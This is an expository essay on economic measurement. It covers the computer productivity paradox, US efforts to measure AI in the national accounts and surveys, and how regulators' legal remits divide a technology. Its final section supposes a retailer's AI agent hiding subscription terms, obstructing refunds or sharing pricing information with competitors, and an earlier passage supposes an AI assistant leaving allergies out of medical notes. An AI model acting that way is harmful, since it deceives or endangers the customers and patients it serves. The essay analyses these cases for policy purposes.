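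Griliches showed how much a research result could depend on the computer industry. Across 143 manufacturing industries, he estimated how much faster total factor productivity grew in those that spent a larger share of their sales revenue on research. For 1973 to 1989 the coefficient was 0.36, which economists can read as a return of about 36 cents a year on each dollar of research. When he removed the computer industry, it fell to 0.13. An economist who excluded computers as an outlier could have concluded that research had lost most of its effect on productivity since the 1960s.

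He then adjusted the figures for electronic components and drugs. For the slightly shorter period from 1978 to 1989, the estimate that excluded computers rose from 0.12 to 0.35, about the same as in the 1960s. Research had apparently kept its value, and the earlier result had come largely from price indexes that counted product improvements in one industry but not in others.

Statisticians could go badly wrong even about a new medicine, a narrow technology that lies wholly within one sector and so should suit a sector-based system. Generic versions of a drug typically cost about half as much as the original brand and took between half and three-quarters of its market. Statisticians treated each generic as a separate product, so the price index did not fall when patients switched. They therefore recorded the fall in spending as a drop in the industry's output.

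### The productivity J-curve

Some of the missing output was work that firms did for themselves. When a firm retrains its staff or redesigns its procedures, it creates something that will last for years, as it does when it puts up a building. National accountants count the building as output but mostly leave out the new procedures, even though the firm's costs include the wages of the people who devised them.

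*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) describes how, as a general-purpose technology spreads, recorded productivity growth is too low in the early years, when firms are reorganising, and too high later, when they collect the benefits. Plotted over time, recorded productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers, who each produce goods worth $100,000 a year. It buys computers and assigns ten workers to reorganise the business for two years. In this example, their work is worth as much as the goods they would otherwise have made. In the third year everyone returns to production, and the new procedures let each worker produce 20 per cent more.

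| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Recorded output | Recorded output per worker | Output per worker, counting the reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $10 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $9 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $12 million | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Recorded output per worker falls by 10 per cent and then rises by a third, because the statistics leave out the $2 million worth of work the firm invested in the new procedures. Actual output per worker stays level for two years and then rises by 20 per cent. Even that 20 per cent overstates the growth in total factor productivity, because part of the extra output is the return on the firm's investment, and the statistics don't count the procedures as an asset when the firm uses them.

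The error need not cancel out across a whole economy, because firms keep starting new projects. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to American data on research, software and computer hardware. Their adjusted total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017, so the gap widened by about 0.3 per cent a year. Software accounted for more of the effect than hardware. Nobody can directly observe how much unrecorded investment goes with each dollar of recorded spending, so these results depend on an estimate of it.

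Some evidence from individual companies suggests that such investment is real. In the 1990s several economists found that corporate spending on computers earned surprisingly high returns. David notes that some of this was to be expected, because computers lost around 20 per cent of their value each year and had to earn more to be worth buying. Most of the remaining excess disappeared once researchers allowed for skilled staff, training and reorganisation, so the returns attributed to computers had apparently included returns on these uncounted investments.

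### Rival explanations of the computer paradox

Although Solow saw computers everywhere, they may still have been too small a share of the economy's capital to add much to growth. Daniel Sichel, who had worked on the question with Stephen Oliner, made this case in 1997, and David summarises his figures. Between 1987 and 1993, computer hardware earned about 0.9 per cent of national income and grew by about 17 per cent a year. Software earned 0.7 per cent and grew by 15 per cent. Multiplying each share by its growth rate gives about 0.15 and 0.11 percentage points, or 0.26 points of output growth a year.

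David accepted that this observation might be valid but said it left the larger mystery unsolved. Total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.45 per cent a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. The small stock of computers explains why they did not reverse this slowdown, but not why it happened. The paradox combined these two questions, and much of the argument came from people answering different ones.

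David's preferred explanation for the missing boost from computers was that they, like electric motors, spread slowly. Using estimates by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, he put computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment at 0.56 per cent in 1979, 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. When Solow made his remark, computers had spread about as far as electric motors had at the start of the twentieth century. Even in 1992, computers' share was only 18.4 per cent.

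Jack Triplett, an economist who specialised in price measurement, thought the comparison between computers and electricity was misleading because computing had become cheaper much faster than electricity ever did. David replied that the price that matters to a business is the cost of useful computing, including software, which Sichel had found fell by 7.9 per cent a year from 1987 to 1993. Electricity prices fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10 per cent a year between 1912 and 1920. These figures make the comparison reasonable, but David himself warned that a similar pattern need not have a similar cause, and that the history of the dynamo did not guarantee a later surge in productivity from computers.

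Another possibility is that the gains really were small. David thought the personal computer was in some ways poorly suited to raising productivity. In the 1970s firms could buy machines built for particular tasks, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. General-purpose personal computers replaced them, and firms then had to pay for training, maintenance and technical support. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Staff might also use the new features to make a letter look better rather than finish it sooner. David did not think anyone had the data to say whether the switch to personal computers had been a mistake.

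The high returns that researchers found inside companies do not disprove this explanation, because those studies mostly measured revenue. A company that uses computers to win customers from a rival earns more revenue, even if the two companies together produce no more than before.

If mismeasurement caused the slowdown, the errors must have grown at about the time productivity growth fell. An error of constant size would reduce the growth rate equally before and after the fall, so it could not explain the difference. The shift towards hard-to-measure sectors that Griliches described did grow over time, so it could be a cause. But David calculated that it reduced the growth of output per hour by only 0.13 percentage points after 1969, less than 12 per cent of the slowdown.

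David also tried a more generous assumption. A commission had concluded that the American consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 points a year. David supposed that a similar error, of between 0.6 and 1.1 points, had affected measured output only after 1966, although nothing in the commission's findings suggested that the error had begun in the late 1960s. Correcting for it would raise total factor productivity growth from 1966 to 1989 to between 0.64 and 1.14 per cent, still well below the earlier rate.

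The best remaining argument that the error was growing concerns new products. Statisticians usually wait until a product has a substantial market before adding it to a price index, and by then much of the fall in its price has already happened. They therefore miss more of the fall in prices when new products make up more of what people buy. David roughly estimated that new products rose from 9 to 46 per cent of the items in an average American supermarket between the mid-1970s and 1992. Computers had made it cheaper to design, track and distribute so many varieties, so they may have added to the error that hid their own effects. David could not quantify how much productivity growth this concealed.

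### The revival after 1995

American productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s, which gave economists a way to test these explanations. When David wrote in January 2000, output per hour was again growing by around 2 per cent a year, and many economists were waiting to see whether this would last. *Recent Productivity Puzzles in the Context of Zvi Griliches' Research* (Gordon, 2002) used figures up to 2000 to repeat Griliches's exercise in more detail.

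Robert Gordon sorted 57 industries into four groups by how hard their output is to measure. The easiest group included agriculture, mining, utilities and makers of fairly crude materials. It also included hairdressing, because haircuts have changed little over the decades. The second group contained most manufacturers of durable goods, including computers. The third contained construction, trade and insurance, and the hardest contained much of finance, health care, law and education.

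The industries whose output is hardest to measure did grow as a share of the economy, as Griliches had said, but the changing mix of industries explained only about 14 per cent of the slowdown after 1972. The slowdown was 1.06 points with 1996 industry weights and 0.92 with 1948 weights. The 14 per cent is close to David's figure, although Gordon used newer data and a finer division of industries.

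Comparing the groups further weakens mismeasurement as an explanation. If statisticians had increasingly missed the gains in finance, health care and law, the recorded slowdown should have been especially large there. Gordon found that it was largest in the group that is easiest to measure and in the group containing construction and trade, and smallest in the hardest-to-measure group and the durable-goods group.

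Then, between 1995 and 2000, productivity grew more slowly in the group that was easiest to measure than in the other three. Gains were now appearing in sectors that Griliches had thought nearly unmeasurable, including trade and finance. The BEA used the same improved methods for the years just before and after 1995, so a change in method probably doesn't explain this. More likely, many of these industries gained little from computers in the 1980s and began to gain more later. The timing is consistent with slow diffusion and the J-curve. It also fits Sichel's argument, because a fast-growing stock of computers eventually becomes large.

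Industry figures are less helpful for showing which industries produced the revival. Stiroh's growth accounting had found a stark difference in total factor productivity between the industries that made computers and those that used them. David thought that part of the difference might come from correcting prices only for computer equipment. The correction raises the recorded output of a computer maker, but also the recorded capital of a bank that buys the computers. Unless the bank's recorded output rises too, the correction lowers its measured total factor productivity.

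The two main statistical agencies also disagreed about parts of the revival. In manufacturing of non-durable goods, such as food and paper, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded faster productivity growth after 1995, while the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) recorded a significant slowdown. Gordon also had to assume that employees in related industries worked the same average hours, because the BEA did not publish hours for each industry.

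### How much of the delay was real

Electricity was slow to appear in productivity statistics almost entirely because the gains themselves came late. In 1900 most factories had not reorganised around electric motors, and those that had only replaced a steam engine with a motor gained little. When factories did reorganise in the 1920s, the gains appeared in the output figures for manufacturing, whose products are fairly easy to count. The statistics may have missed some benefits, such as cleaner and better-lit workshops, but they could not have missed a surge that large.

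The growing weight of hard-to-measure sectors explains about an eighth of the productivity slowdown in the computer era. The share of computers' benefits that went unrecorded was probably larger. If statisticians missed half the improvement in services in both the 1950s and the 1980s, the comparison between the two decades would be accurate, but both totals would be too low. The calculation in which a one-point gain shows up as 0.3 points concerns how much goes unrecorded, while Griliches's critics were mostly arguing about how much the unrecorded part had changed.

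Dividing the economy into sectors caused only some of these measurement problems. Nobody has a good measure of what a lawyer or a hospital produces, and combining the sectors would not provide one. The accounting rule behind the J-curve applies in every industry. The clearest sector-based error came in 1986, when the BEA corrected prices for the computer industry but not for the suppliers and related industries that shared its technology. General-purpose technologies are especially prone to this kind of error. Bad luck can also obscure their effects, as it did when the heaviest buyers of computers happened to be the sectors with the weakest statistics.

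The errors ran in both directions. Gordon found signs that official indexes had understated the rise in clothing prices, which makes output seem to grow too fast. For women's dresses in the Sears catalogue, an index that allowed for quality rose by 3.7 per cent a year between 1914 and 1985, compared with 2.2 per cent for the closest official index. Even after the correction, the published figures probably understated the fall in computer prices. Nobody had compared mainframes directly with the personal computers that replaced them, and Gordon's rough calculation suggested that prices had fallen by more than 35 per cent a year between 1972 and 1987, rather than the published 21 per cent.

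A survey question like the census question about motors is useful only if respondents can answer it. In 1988 American firms received a voluntary survey question about how much of their research spending went to basic research. Griliches reports that fewer than half answered, and that estimates of industry's spending on basic research ranged from $2.5 billion to $8.2 billion.

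## How statisticians try to measure AI across industries

The American national accounts have no line for AI. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the accounts by industry and by product, and AI is not classified as an industry because its production is spread across many sectors, as the bureau's director explains (Arora 2026). Statisticians can still try to separate AI from the categories that contain it, or ask businesses whether they use AI.

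### How the accounts record AI

BEA's supply and use tables set out what each industry produces and who buys it. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives simple examples of how AI enters these tables. In one, a telephone company pays a software designer $100 for a customer service application that contains AI. The accounts record $100 of investment in software and don't distinguish this application from one without AI.

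In another example, the designer uses AI as a tool, paying $25 for three months' use of a code generator to write an application that it sells for $100. Because the licence is short, accountants treat the $25 as an everyday input like electricity rather than as an investment.

| | Application with AI inside it | Application written with an AI code generator |
|---|---|---|
| Sale price, counted as software investment | $100 | $100 |
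| Inputs the designer buys | $20 (rent, electricity and so on) | $25 (code generator) |
| Value added by the designer | $80 | $75 |
| Value added by its suppliers | $20 | $25 |
| Addition to GDP | $100 | $100 |

Highfill and colleagues warn against saying that AI contributed $25 in the second case, because any time the code generator saves will show up in the designer's own surplus, which is roughly its profit. If the designer can now do the job with $25 less in wages, its wage bill falls from $55 to $30 and its surplus rises from $20 to $45. GDP is still $100, and the tables would look the same if the designer had cut its employees' pay by $25 instead.

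In this example, the bureau's economists gave the AI supplier its own column, but the real tables have no such column and would probably group the supplier with many other software publishers. If the telephone company built the first application with its own staff, the accounts would credit the telecommunications industry with $50 of research and $50 of software.

Imports also affect how much AI shows up in GDP. If an American company buys $100 of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100. Accountants subtract imports, so GDP does not change. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) describes how imported chips, servers and networking equipment offset part of the AI investment boom's contribution to GDP. The accounting is correct because the servers were made abroad, but it makes GDP a poor guide to how much AI equipment American companies are installing.

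Some of the thousands of product categories in the tables are very narrow. Highfill and colleagues note that BEA tracks three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking (solid tooth, inserted tooth and other) but has no category for AI alone. This is weak evidence that statistics favour narrow technologies, because engineering services, an old and familiar activity, has only one category. The tables can be no more detailed than the data behind them, and those data are probably better for manufactured goods than for services, whatever the technology.

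### A satellite account for AI

When an activity spans several industries, national accountants can build a satellite account, a supplementary set of accounts that brings the activity together and leaves the main accounts unchanged. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has produced them for tourism, outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy. In 2022 the digital economy made up 10.0 per cent of GDP and the marine economy 1.8 per cent. Satellite accounts may overlap, which industry codes do not allow, so AI software could count towards both an AI account and the digital economy account.

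BEA builds most satellite accounts in three steps. Its staff first decide which product categories contain the activity. Where a category also contains other things, they estimate the relevant share. They then work out from the supply and use tables which industries produced that share, and the value added, employment and pay associated with it. For a tourism account, for example, they would include restaurant meals, estimate what share travellers ate, and count that share of restaurants' output and jobs as tourism.

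The first difficulty in measuring AI is defining it. The US patent office counts AI hardware. The Census Bureau's definition covers computer systems and software, but its examples include data analytics, which many businesses were doing long before they thought they were using AI. Highfill and colleagues say there is also a case for including data centre construction.

Estimating the shares is harder still, because chips, software, computer services and research all mix AI with other products:

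- Trade statistics have dozens of semiconductor categories, but none separates AI chips from the rest.
- The data firm IDC sells estimates of AI revenue, which BEA might need special funding to buy.
- Chip companies such as Nvidia publish financial reports, but these may not separate American production from foreign production.
- Official figures count data scientists and software testers by industry, but these people also do work unrelated to AI, so the figures could serve only as an upper limit.

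Government surveys have occasionally asked companies useful questions about AI. In a survey for 2019, 2,590 companies reported spending money on AI research. In another, about 0.5 per cent of private firms said they had sold AI technologies between 2016 and 2018. The agencies have not asked either question consistently since. The Bureau of Economic Analysis would also need price indexes for AI products. Without them, it could repeat the mistakes it once made with computers.

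A new satellite account often takes years, and Congress or another agency usually funds it. But in June 2026 Arora promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year, covering activities such as data centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. After an executive order on 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, BEA still described the statistics as planned.

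The 2025 System of National Accounts, an international standard that the UN Statistical Commission adopted in March 2025, treats AI as a type of computer software and recommends that countries show it separately within their software figures. Countries are expected to adopt the standard around 2029 or 2030. The telephone company's $100 application could then appear as investment in AI, but the $25 licence for the code generator would not, because software counts as an asset only if a business uses it for more than a year. Many businesses rent AI by the month, so figures for AI investment would miss much of that use.

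### Looking for AI's effects in industry figures

BEA's industry accounts have no line for AI. To look for its effects, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares industries that used AI relatively heavily with other industries, before and after the start of 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI, productivity growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

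They ranked 19 sectors by the share of businesses that said they had used or tested AI by 2022. The top quarter, which they called AI-intensive, consisted of information, real estate, professional services, company management and education. They then compared average total factor productivity growth in the more detailed industries within these sectors with that in the rest of the private economy.

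| Growth per year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-intensive industries | 0.75% | 2.01% | +1.26 points |
| Other industries | 0.47% | −0.41% | −0.88 points |

The gap between the two changes is about 2.1 percentage points a year and is statistically significant. That would be a very large effect for a technology that few businesses were using. But about two-fifths of the gap comes from falling productivity in the other industries, so the result depends heavily on whether AI was the only thing that affected the two groups differently.

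Highfill and Samuels then ranked the sectors by their AI use in 2018, still treating 2022 as the year AI's effects could begin. Finance replaced education in the AI-intensive group, and the other four sectors stayed. The estimated gain fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Other results changed less. Labour, for example, contributed less to output growth in the AI-intensive industries under both rankings, by about 0.8 points a year under the first and 0.9 under the second. Highfill and Samuels have not yet tested other starting years.

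The productivity result is hard to credit to AI because so few businesses used it. In 2022 a sector could be in the top quarter with only about 7 per cent of its businesses using or testing AI. If AI users produced 10 per cent of an industry's output, their productivity would have had to grow about 20 percentage points a year faster than other firms' to raise the industry's growth by two points. Recovery from the pandemic may also explain the result, since software firms and consultancies could work remotely more easily than hotels. The AI-intensive group also included companies that make AI, so the result may combine gains from producing the technology with gains from using it.

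An average for a whole industry may be too crude to reveal much, because it can hide differences within the industry. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels used workers' own reports of AI use, broken down by state and industry. They found that output since 2020 had grown more strongly where workers reported more use. The pattern did not appear when they used Census Bureau figures, which they had only by industry. They describe the relationship as a correlation, so it does not establish that AI raised output.

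### An estimate of "AI GDP"

*Measuring the AI economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats AI as a single sector, whatever industries its producers belong to. It combines research, training new models and running models for users, and bases its estimate on the computing involved. A companion policy brief from the Peterson Institute (2026) puts the resulting "AI GDP" at roughly $250 billion in 2025, about the size of the American scheduled passenger airline industry and a little under 1 per cent of American GDP.

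Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output grows much faster once they adjust for quality. Spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, to about 2.4 times the previous year's level. Raw computing capacity more than tripled each year, because chips became more efficient and a dollar bought more capacity. They then allowed for better models, using the falling price of a fixed level of performance and the pace at which better algorithms reduce the computing a task needs. With these adjustments, AI output each year was more than 21 times that of the year before. Getting 21 times the output for 2.4 times the spending implies that the price of a given amount of AI fell by almost 90 per cent a year.

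This kind of adjustment is standard for computers, and leaving it out would treat a much better model as the same product. But a buyer may not value the improvement as much as the index does. A hospital that pays a tenth as much for the same consultation notes has saved money, though it does not have ten times as many useful notes. Estimates based on computing also count effort rather than results, so a failed training run adds to the total. (National accountants have the same problem with research, which they mostly value at cost.)

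Growth this fast also makes it hard to measure how much AI adds to the economy. Suppose AI GDP was about $100 billion in 2024, as the growth in spending suggests, and grew 26-fold in real terms the next year. At 2024 prices, 2025 output would have been worth about $2.6 trillion, and the increase would have added eight to nine percentage points to American economic growth. At 2025 prices, 2024 output would have been worth less than $10 billion, and the increase would have added about 0.8 points. Official statisticians average the two methods, which usually give similar answers, but here the estimate depends more on the choice of prices than on what happened in the economy. Much of this output, like the $25 code generator, is also an input to other businesses and adds nothing to GDP until they sell something.

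Korinek and McKelvey present their figures as a complement to the national accounts and possible building blocks for a satellite account, which is a reasonable use for them. Korinek also holds a post at Anthropic, one of the companies whose growth the estimate describes. Another possible reason why AI is hard to find in GDP, suggested in the newsletter Import AI, is that the data centre boom is not yet large enough to raise GDP much. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, although AI developers already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

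### Asking businesses whether they use AI

American statisticians asked about AI well before most people were interested in it. The Annual Business Survey, which the Census Bureau runs with the National Science Foundation, samples around 230,000 employers a year. Its 2019 edition, which came out about three years before ChatGPT, asked about AI use between 2016 and 2018.

Highfill and Samuels counted every business that reported using or testing AI, and found that the share rose from 3.4 per cent in 2018 to 5.2 per cent in 2022. The share that answered "don't know" rose from 6.7 to 24.6 per cent. The 2021 survey did not offer that answer, and the definition of AI and the other possible answers also changed between editions. Some editions distinguished heavy use from light use, but Highfill and Samuels could not use this information because others did not.

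The Annual Business Survey is also slow, so in September 2023 the Census Bureau added AI to its fortnightly Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), each round goes to 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million, each of which receives it every twelve weeks. At first the survey asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. From November 2025 it asked about AI in "any of its business functions". A shop that used AI only to write job advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

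According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the rate rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025, and then to about 18 per cent when the wording changed. Somebody who missed the change might think that AI use had nearly doubled in a few weeks. The older series could also mislead. In September 2025 a widely shared chart suggested that use was falling among large firms, from around 14 to 12 per cent. Under the new question their rate rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to about 40 per cent in October.

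Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the U.S. Census Bureau's figures up to 1 November 2026, when 25.0 per cent of all American employers and 25.3 per cent of those in health care and social assistance reported using AI. Within that sector, doctors' offices and other outpatient services were about twice as likely to use AI as nursing homes and other residential care. AI use varies more across the whole economy, and in the bureau's figures to early May the information sector was far ahead of retail.

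The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026 to comply with the executive order on terminology. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Between the last survey with the old wording and the first with the new, the rate in health care fell from 27.6 to 24.6 per cent, while the national rate barely moved. The new term may have confused some respondents, but the health care figure had also dropped by three points between two earlier surveys, in February, when the wording stayed the same.

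AI companies can also use their own records of what customers do. Anthropic, for example, publishes an index that sorts conversations with its Claude models by the kind of work involved. Such records do not depend on a manager's memory and can cover millions of conversations. But each company has records of only its own customers, and it may not know what industry a user works in, especially if the user reaches the model through another firm's software.

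### Why surveys disagree

Other surveys give very different rates of AI adoption from the Census Bureau's. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the bureau's figures with a survey of individuals. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) discusses a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and software. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) calculates the Census Bureau's rate in two ways.

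| Measure | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| American employers that used AI in the last two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Firms whose executives say they actively use AI (US, UK, Germany, Australia) | Published February 2026 | 69% |
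| Ramp's customers that paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| People who told McKinsey that their organisation regularly uses AI | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The first two rates differ only in how much each firm counts. If a town has nine shops of ten workers each, none of which uses AI, and one factory of 910 workers that does, then 10 per cent of firms use AI, and 91 per cent of workers are employed by a firm that uses it. The unweighted rate is better for estimating how many businesses a new rule would affect, and the weighted rate is closer to the share of the economy involved. The weighted rate does not measure how many of the factory's workers use AI.

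Weighting also explains much of the contrast between hospitals and the rest of their sector. More than three-quarters of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, but the sector also includes dentists, child care centres and many other small employers, and the Census Bureau's main rate gives each of them the same weight as a hospital.

McKinsey's rate is high partly because of who answered its survey. The 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and 36 per cent worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. That is true of Ramp's customers, but it is about twice the rate in the Census Bureau's survey.

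Payment records can also undercount, because they leave out free tools and AI that comes as part of other software. Informal use is harder to measure. If an employee uses a free chatbot to write a report without telling anyone, the employee would count as a user in a survey of workers, but the manager would tell the Census Bureau that the business does not use AI. Such use probably explains part of the gap between 18 and 41 per cent, although large employers account for some of it too. The two surveys also differ because the survey of individuals asks only about generative AI.

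The Census Bureau's survey is the best of these sources for following change over time, provided its wording stays the same. Its rate of AI use rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. Businesses have also predicted their own use fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that over 20 per cent expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June 21.7 per cent said they did.

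These rates are a poor guide to how much businesses use AI. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. In the Census Bureau's survey, 95.7 per cent of firms said between November 2025 and February 2026 that AI had not changed their total employment. Firms that reported a change were almost evenly split between increases and decreases. AI use is spreading quickly across American industries, but most businesses still use it lightly or not at all.

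### Use without harm

None of these measures records harm. A hospital whose AI assistant leaves allergies out of its notes gives the Census Bureau the same answer as one whose assistant works perfectly. Payment records would show both hospitals paying for the software, and a satellite account would count the software's production the same way in either case. The Census Bureau asks firms whether AI has raised or lowered their employment, so it could ask a similar question about errors or accidents, but many firms might not know the answer or might not want to give it. For now, anyone looking for such cases has to turn to incident databases, which are separate from official statistics.

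Current plans to improve the statistics mostly concern jobs and output. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for the main statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labour market, and two bills in Congress would combine this work in an AI Workforce Research Hub, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes adding data on AI investment and use to the national accounts.

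Even a complete set of accounts for AI would be a poor measure of the harm it causes. If a patient has an allergic reaction because of an error in an AI-written medical note, the hospital's treatment of the reaction counts as output and raises GDP.

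## How legal remits divide a technology among regulators

Statistical agencies can learn about AI by adding a question to a survey. Regulators have less freedom because they can act only where a statute gives them power, and many of the relevant statutes predate the technology.

A statute usually sets a regulator's remit by describing a product, an actor or an activity. American law gives the FDA power over medical devices and defines a device partly by what it is for. Federal health privacy law binds particular actors, mainly insurers, hospitals and doctors. In Britain the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises firms that carry out listed activities, such as arranging insurance or advising on investments. A technology comes within a remit only when somebody uses it in a way that fits the description.

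How a company describes its product can matter more than what the product does. Software counts as a medical device in the UK only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An AI assistant marketed for "wellbeing or emotional support" is therefore unlikely to qualify, according to *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025). Two companies could sell nearly identical chatbots to people with depression, and the device rules might bind only the one that advertised its product as a treatment.

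### Overlap, underlap and remits without powers

*Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), by the legal scholar Jacob Gersen, examines how statutes divide authority among agencies. Jurisdiction overlaps when a legislature gives two or more agencies power over the same matter, and underlaps when it gives no agency power over part of a field.

Legislators may create overlap on purpose. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, discuss the many cases in which Congress has given several American agencies fragmented or overlapping powers. A review of their article in Jotwell, an online law journal, mentions theories in which Congress benefits from the redundancy. If one agency neglects a problem, for instance, another may take it up. But firms can face conflicting demands, and each agency can wait for another to act. Freeman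 and Rossi recommend better coordination, which does little for underlap, where no agency has the necessary power.

A regulator may also have jurisdiction but little ability to use it. It may lack the power to impose fines or inspect a product before sale, or it may have no staff who understand the technology. British policy on AI runs this risk. *New rules?* (Smakman and Davies, 2024) describes how the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to AI within their remits. The government gave them no new statutory powers and little money. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to build AI skills across all of them.

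Overlap, missing staff and underlap are hard to tell apart from outside, since people may notice only that nobody has acted. But coordination helps with overlap, funding helps with missing staff, and underlap usually requires a new law or a new interpretation of an existing one.

### A lawn grass that escaped the rules

In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight of genetic engineering among three agencies under existing laws. The Department of Agriculture (USDA) would regulate plants that might harm other plants, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pesticides, and the FDA food and drugs. The framework was based on the view that any risk came from the product, not the technique used to make it.

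USDA's authority came from laws against plant pests, organisms that damage plants. Its 1987 rules therefore covered an engineered plant if the developer had used a plant pest, or genetic material from one, to make it. This included most engineered plants at the time, because engineers often inserted new genes with *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants. Coverage therefore depended on the laboratory technique used, despite the framework's reasoning.

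The lawn-care company Scotts Miracle-Gro then developed a Kentucky bluegrass that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. It took the genetic material from other plants and shot it into the grass's cells on tiny metal particles, without using any plant pest. In July 2011 USDA confirmed that its rules for engineered plants did not apply to the grass. If Scotts had inserted the same genes with the bacterium, it would have had to notify the department or get a permit before field trials.

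The other agencies could not fill the gap. The EPA regulated the weedkiller but not the grass, because a plant that tolerates a weedkiller is not a pesticide. USDA had a separate power over noxious weeds but declined campaigners' request to use it on the grass, so the outcome was partly due to a decision rather than to limits on the agencies' legal powers.

The gap widened as engineers adopted newer methods. In 2016 USDA gave a similar answer about a mushroom that a scientist had edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly. The department had proposed new rules in 2008 and withdrawn them in 2015, and it proposed and withdrew another set in 2017. In May 2020, nearly nine years after the decision on the grass, it adopted rules based on a plant's new trait rather than on whether its maker had used a plant pest, though they exempted many gene-edited plants. USDA did this without a new statute. In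 December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the 2020 rules, and the old ones returned.

### Health data outside health law

Whether American health privacy law protects information depends on who holds it. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 led to a privacy rule that most covered organisations had to follow from 2003. The rule binds insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors who handle data for them. It limits what a doctor's office may do with the information that a patient is pregnant, but it usually does not apply if she enters the same information in an app that she downloaded herself.

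In 2009 Congress required firms outside HIPAA that keep personal health records to tell customers about breaches. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces general consumer law, issued a rule that year but first enforced it more than 13 years later. Until then it relied on its older power over unfair and deceptive practices, under which it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence. Flo Health, which makes an app for tracking periods and pregnancy, settled an FTC case in January 2021 without paying a fine. The FTC had alleged that the company promised to keep users' health data private and then shared it with outside firms, including Facebook and Google.

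The FTC first enforced the breach rule in February 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription discount service that agreed to pay $1.5 million. The agency treated the company's deliberate sharing of data without permission as a breach, and in 2024 it wrote that interpretation into the rule.

General consumer law took more than a decade to reach the apps, and it gave users weaker protection than hospital patients have. The FTC's case against Flo depended on a broken promise. The agency would have had a harder case against an app that disclosed its data sharing in terms that few people read.

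Regulatory gaps can arise even with products that are not general-purpose technologies, such as a lawn grass or a period tracker. AI adds a further difficulty because one system can fall within several regulators' remits while the company that built its model falls within none.

### One AI agent and four regulators

Four British regulators coordinate their work on digital services through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) examines an imagined AI agent under all four remits. AI agents are systems that plan a task and carry it out, for example by making a payment, with limited supervision. The imagined agent is a large retailer's customer assistant that recommends products, books deliveries, starts refunds and offers personalised discounts. It can read customers' purchase histories and place orders up to a spending limit.

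The assistant clearly falls within the remit of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in every sector. If the assistant decides by itself whether to offer credit to a customer, further rules on automated decisions may apply, including a requirement for meaningful human involvement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also covers the whole economy, could act if the assistant hid the terms of a subscription, obstructed refunds or exchanged sensitive pricing information with competitors.

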